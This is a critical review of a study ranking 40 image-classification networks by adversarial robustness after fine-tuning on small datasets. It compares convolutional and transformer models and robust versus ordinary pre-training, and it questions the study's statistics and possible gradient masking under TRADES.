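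A convolutional network came first on all six datasets. The best overall, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet and fine-tuned with TRADES, scored 2,281 points. One plausible reason is that a convolution applies the same small filter across the whole image, so a convolutional network has less to learn from a small dataset than a transformer does. But convolution alone isn't enough, since an ordinary ResNet-50 finished 64th even with the better of its two training losses. Convolution-transformer hybrids took second and third place, and two transformers were in the top ten.

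This is consistent with transformers' advantage on ImageNet under new norms. Those transformers were adversarially trained on over a million images, and the rankings here also count clean accuracy, ℓ∞ accuracy and performance under corruptions.

Five of the 40 networks had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. These networks took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only 5 epochs or changed only the final layer, but the best of them came ninth after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. This makes sense because a new final layer can't repair features that an attacker can easily change, whereas longer fine-tuning can make features from ordinary pre-training robust.

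The ninth place partly reflects the amount of data, since several of the networks ahead had trained on much larger collections. The fairest comparison is with the same architectures after ordinary training on the same 1,000-class ImageNet. These are their points after 50 epochs, using the better loss for each:

| Network | Ordinary pre-training | Robust pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 1,938 | 1,974 |
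| ConvNeXt-T | 1,681 | 1,495 |
| ViT-B | 1,267 | 1,122 |
| DeiT-S (a small transformer) | 917 | 1,539 |
| ResNet-50 | 726 | 1,255 |

Robust pre-training greatly improved the two weakest networks, made little difference to the strongest, and worsened the other two. The paper also found that moving from medium to large networks brought much smaller gains with robust pre-training (12%) than with ordinary supervised pre-training (43%).

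The paper also suggests using a different loss for fine-tuning than for robust pre-training, because the best robustly pretrained network had switched losses on five of the six datasets. The evidence for this is thin. If switching and keeping the same loss were equally likely to win, switching would win on at least five of six datasets 11% of the time, although the paper reports a p-value of 0.041. All five networks that switched had also been pretrained with standard adversarial training, so switching meant fine-tuning with TRADES, which usually did better anyway.

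After 50 epochs, the best combination averaged 66% accuracy over the 30 tests. The best after 5 epochs averaged 26%, and the top-ranked combination when only a new final layer was trained averaged 30%. Robust pre-training is therefore the best choice on a small training budget, but the resulting classifier may still be too inaccurate to use.

The team spent the same 140 minutes tuning every combination, so it ran fewer trials on large networks than on small ones. Developers face similar limits, but the large networks may do better with more tuning time. No network had more than 90 million parameters, and the test sets had at most 1,000 images.

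The results for TRADES need an additional check. The team fixed its penalty weight β at 1 instead of the usual 6, because standard adversarial training has no similar setting to tune. Li and colleagues found frequent gradient masking at that value. According to the appendix, the team also cycled through the available perturbations from one test image to the next. If each image was tested against only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, networks with masked gradients could score too high. Running all four attacks on every image, with β at both 1 and 6, would show whether TRADES's lead is real.
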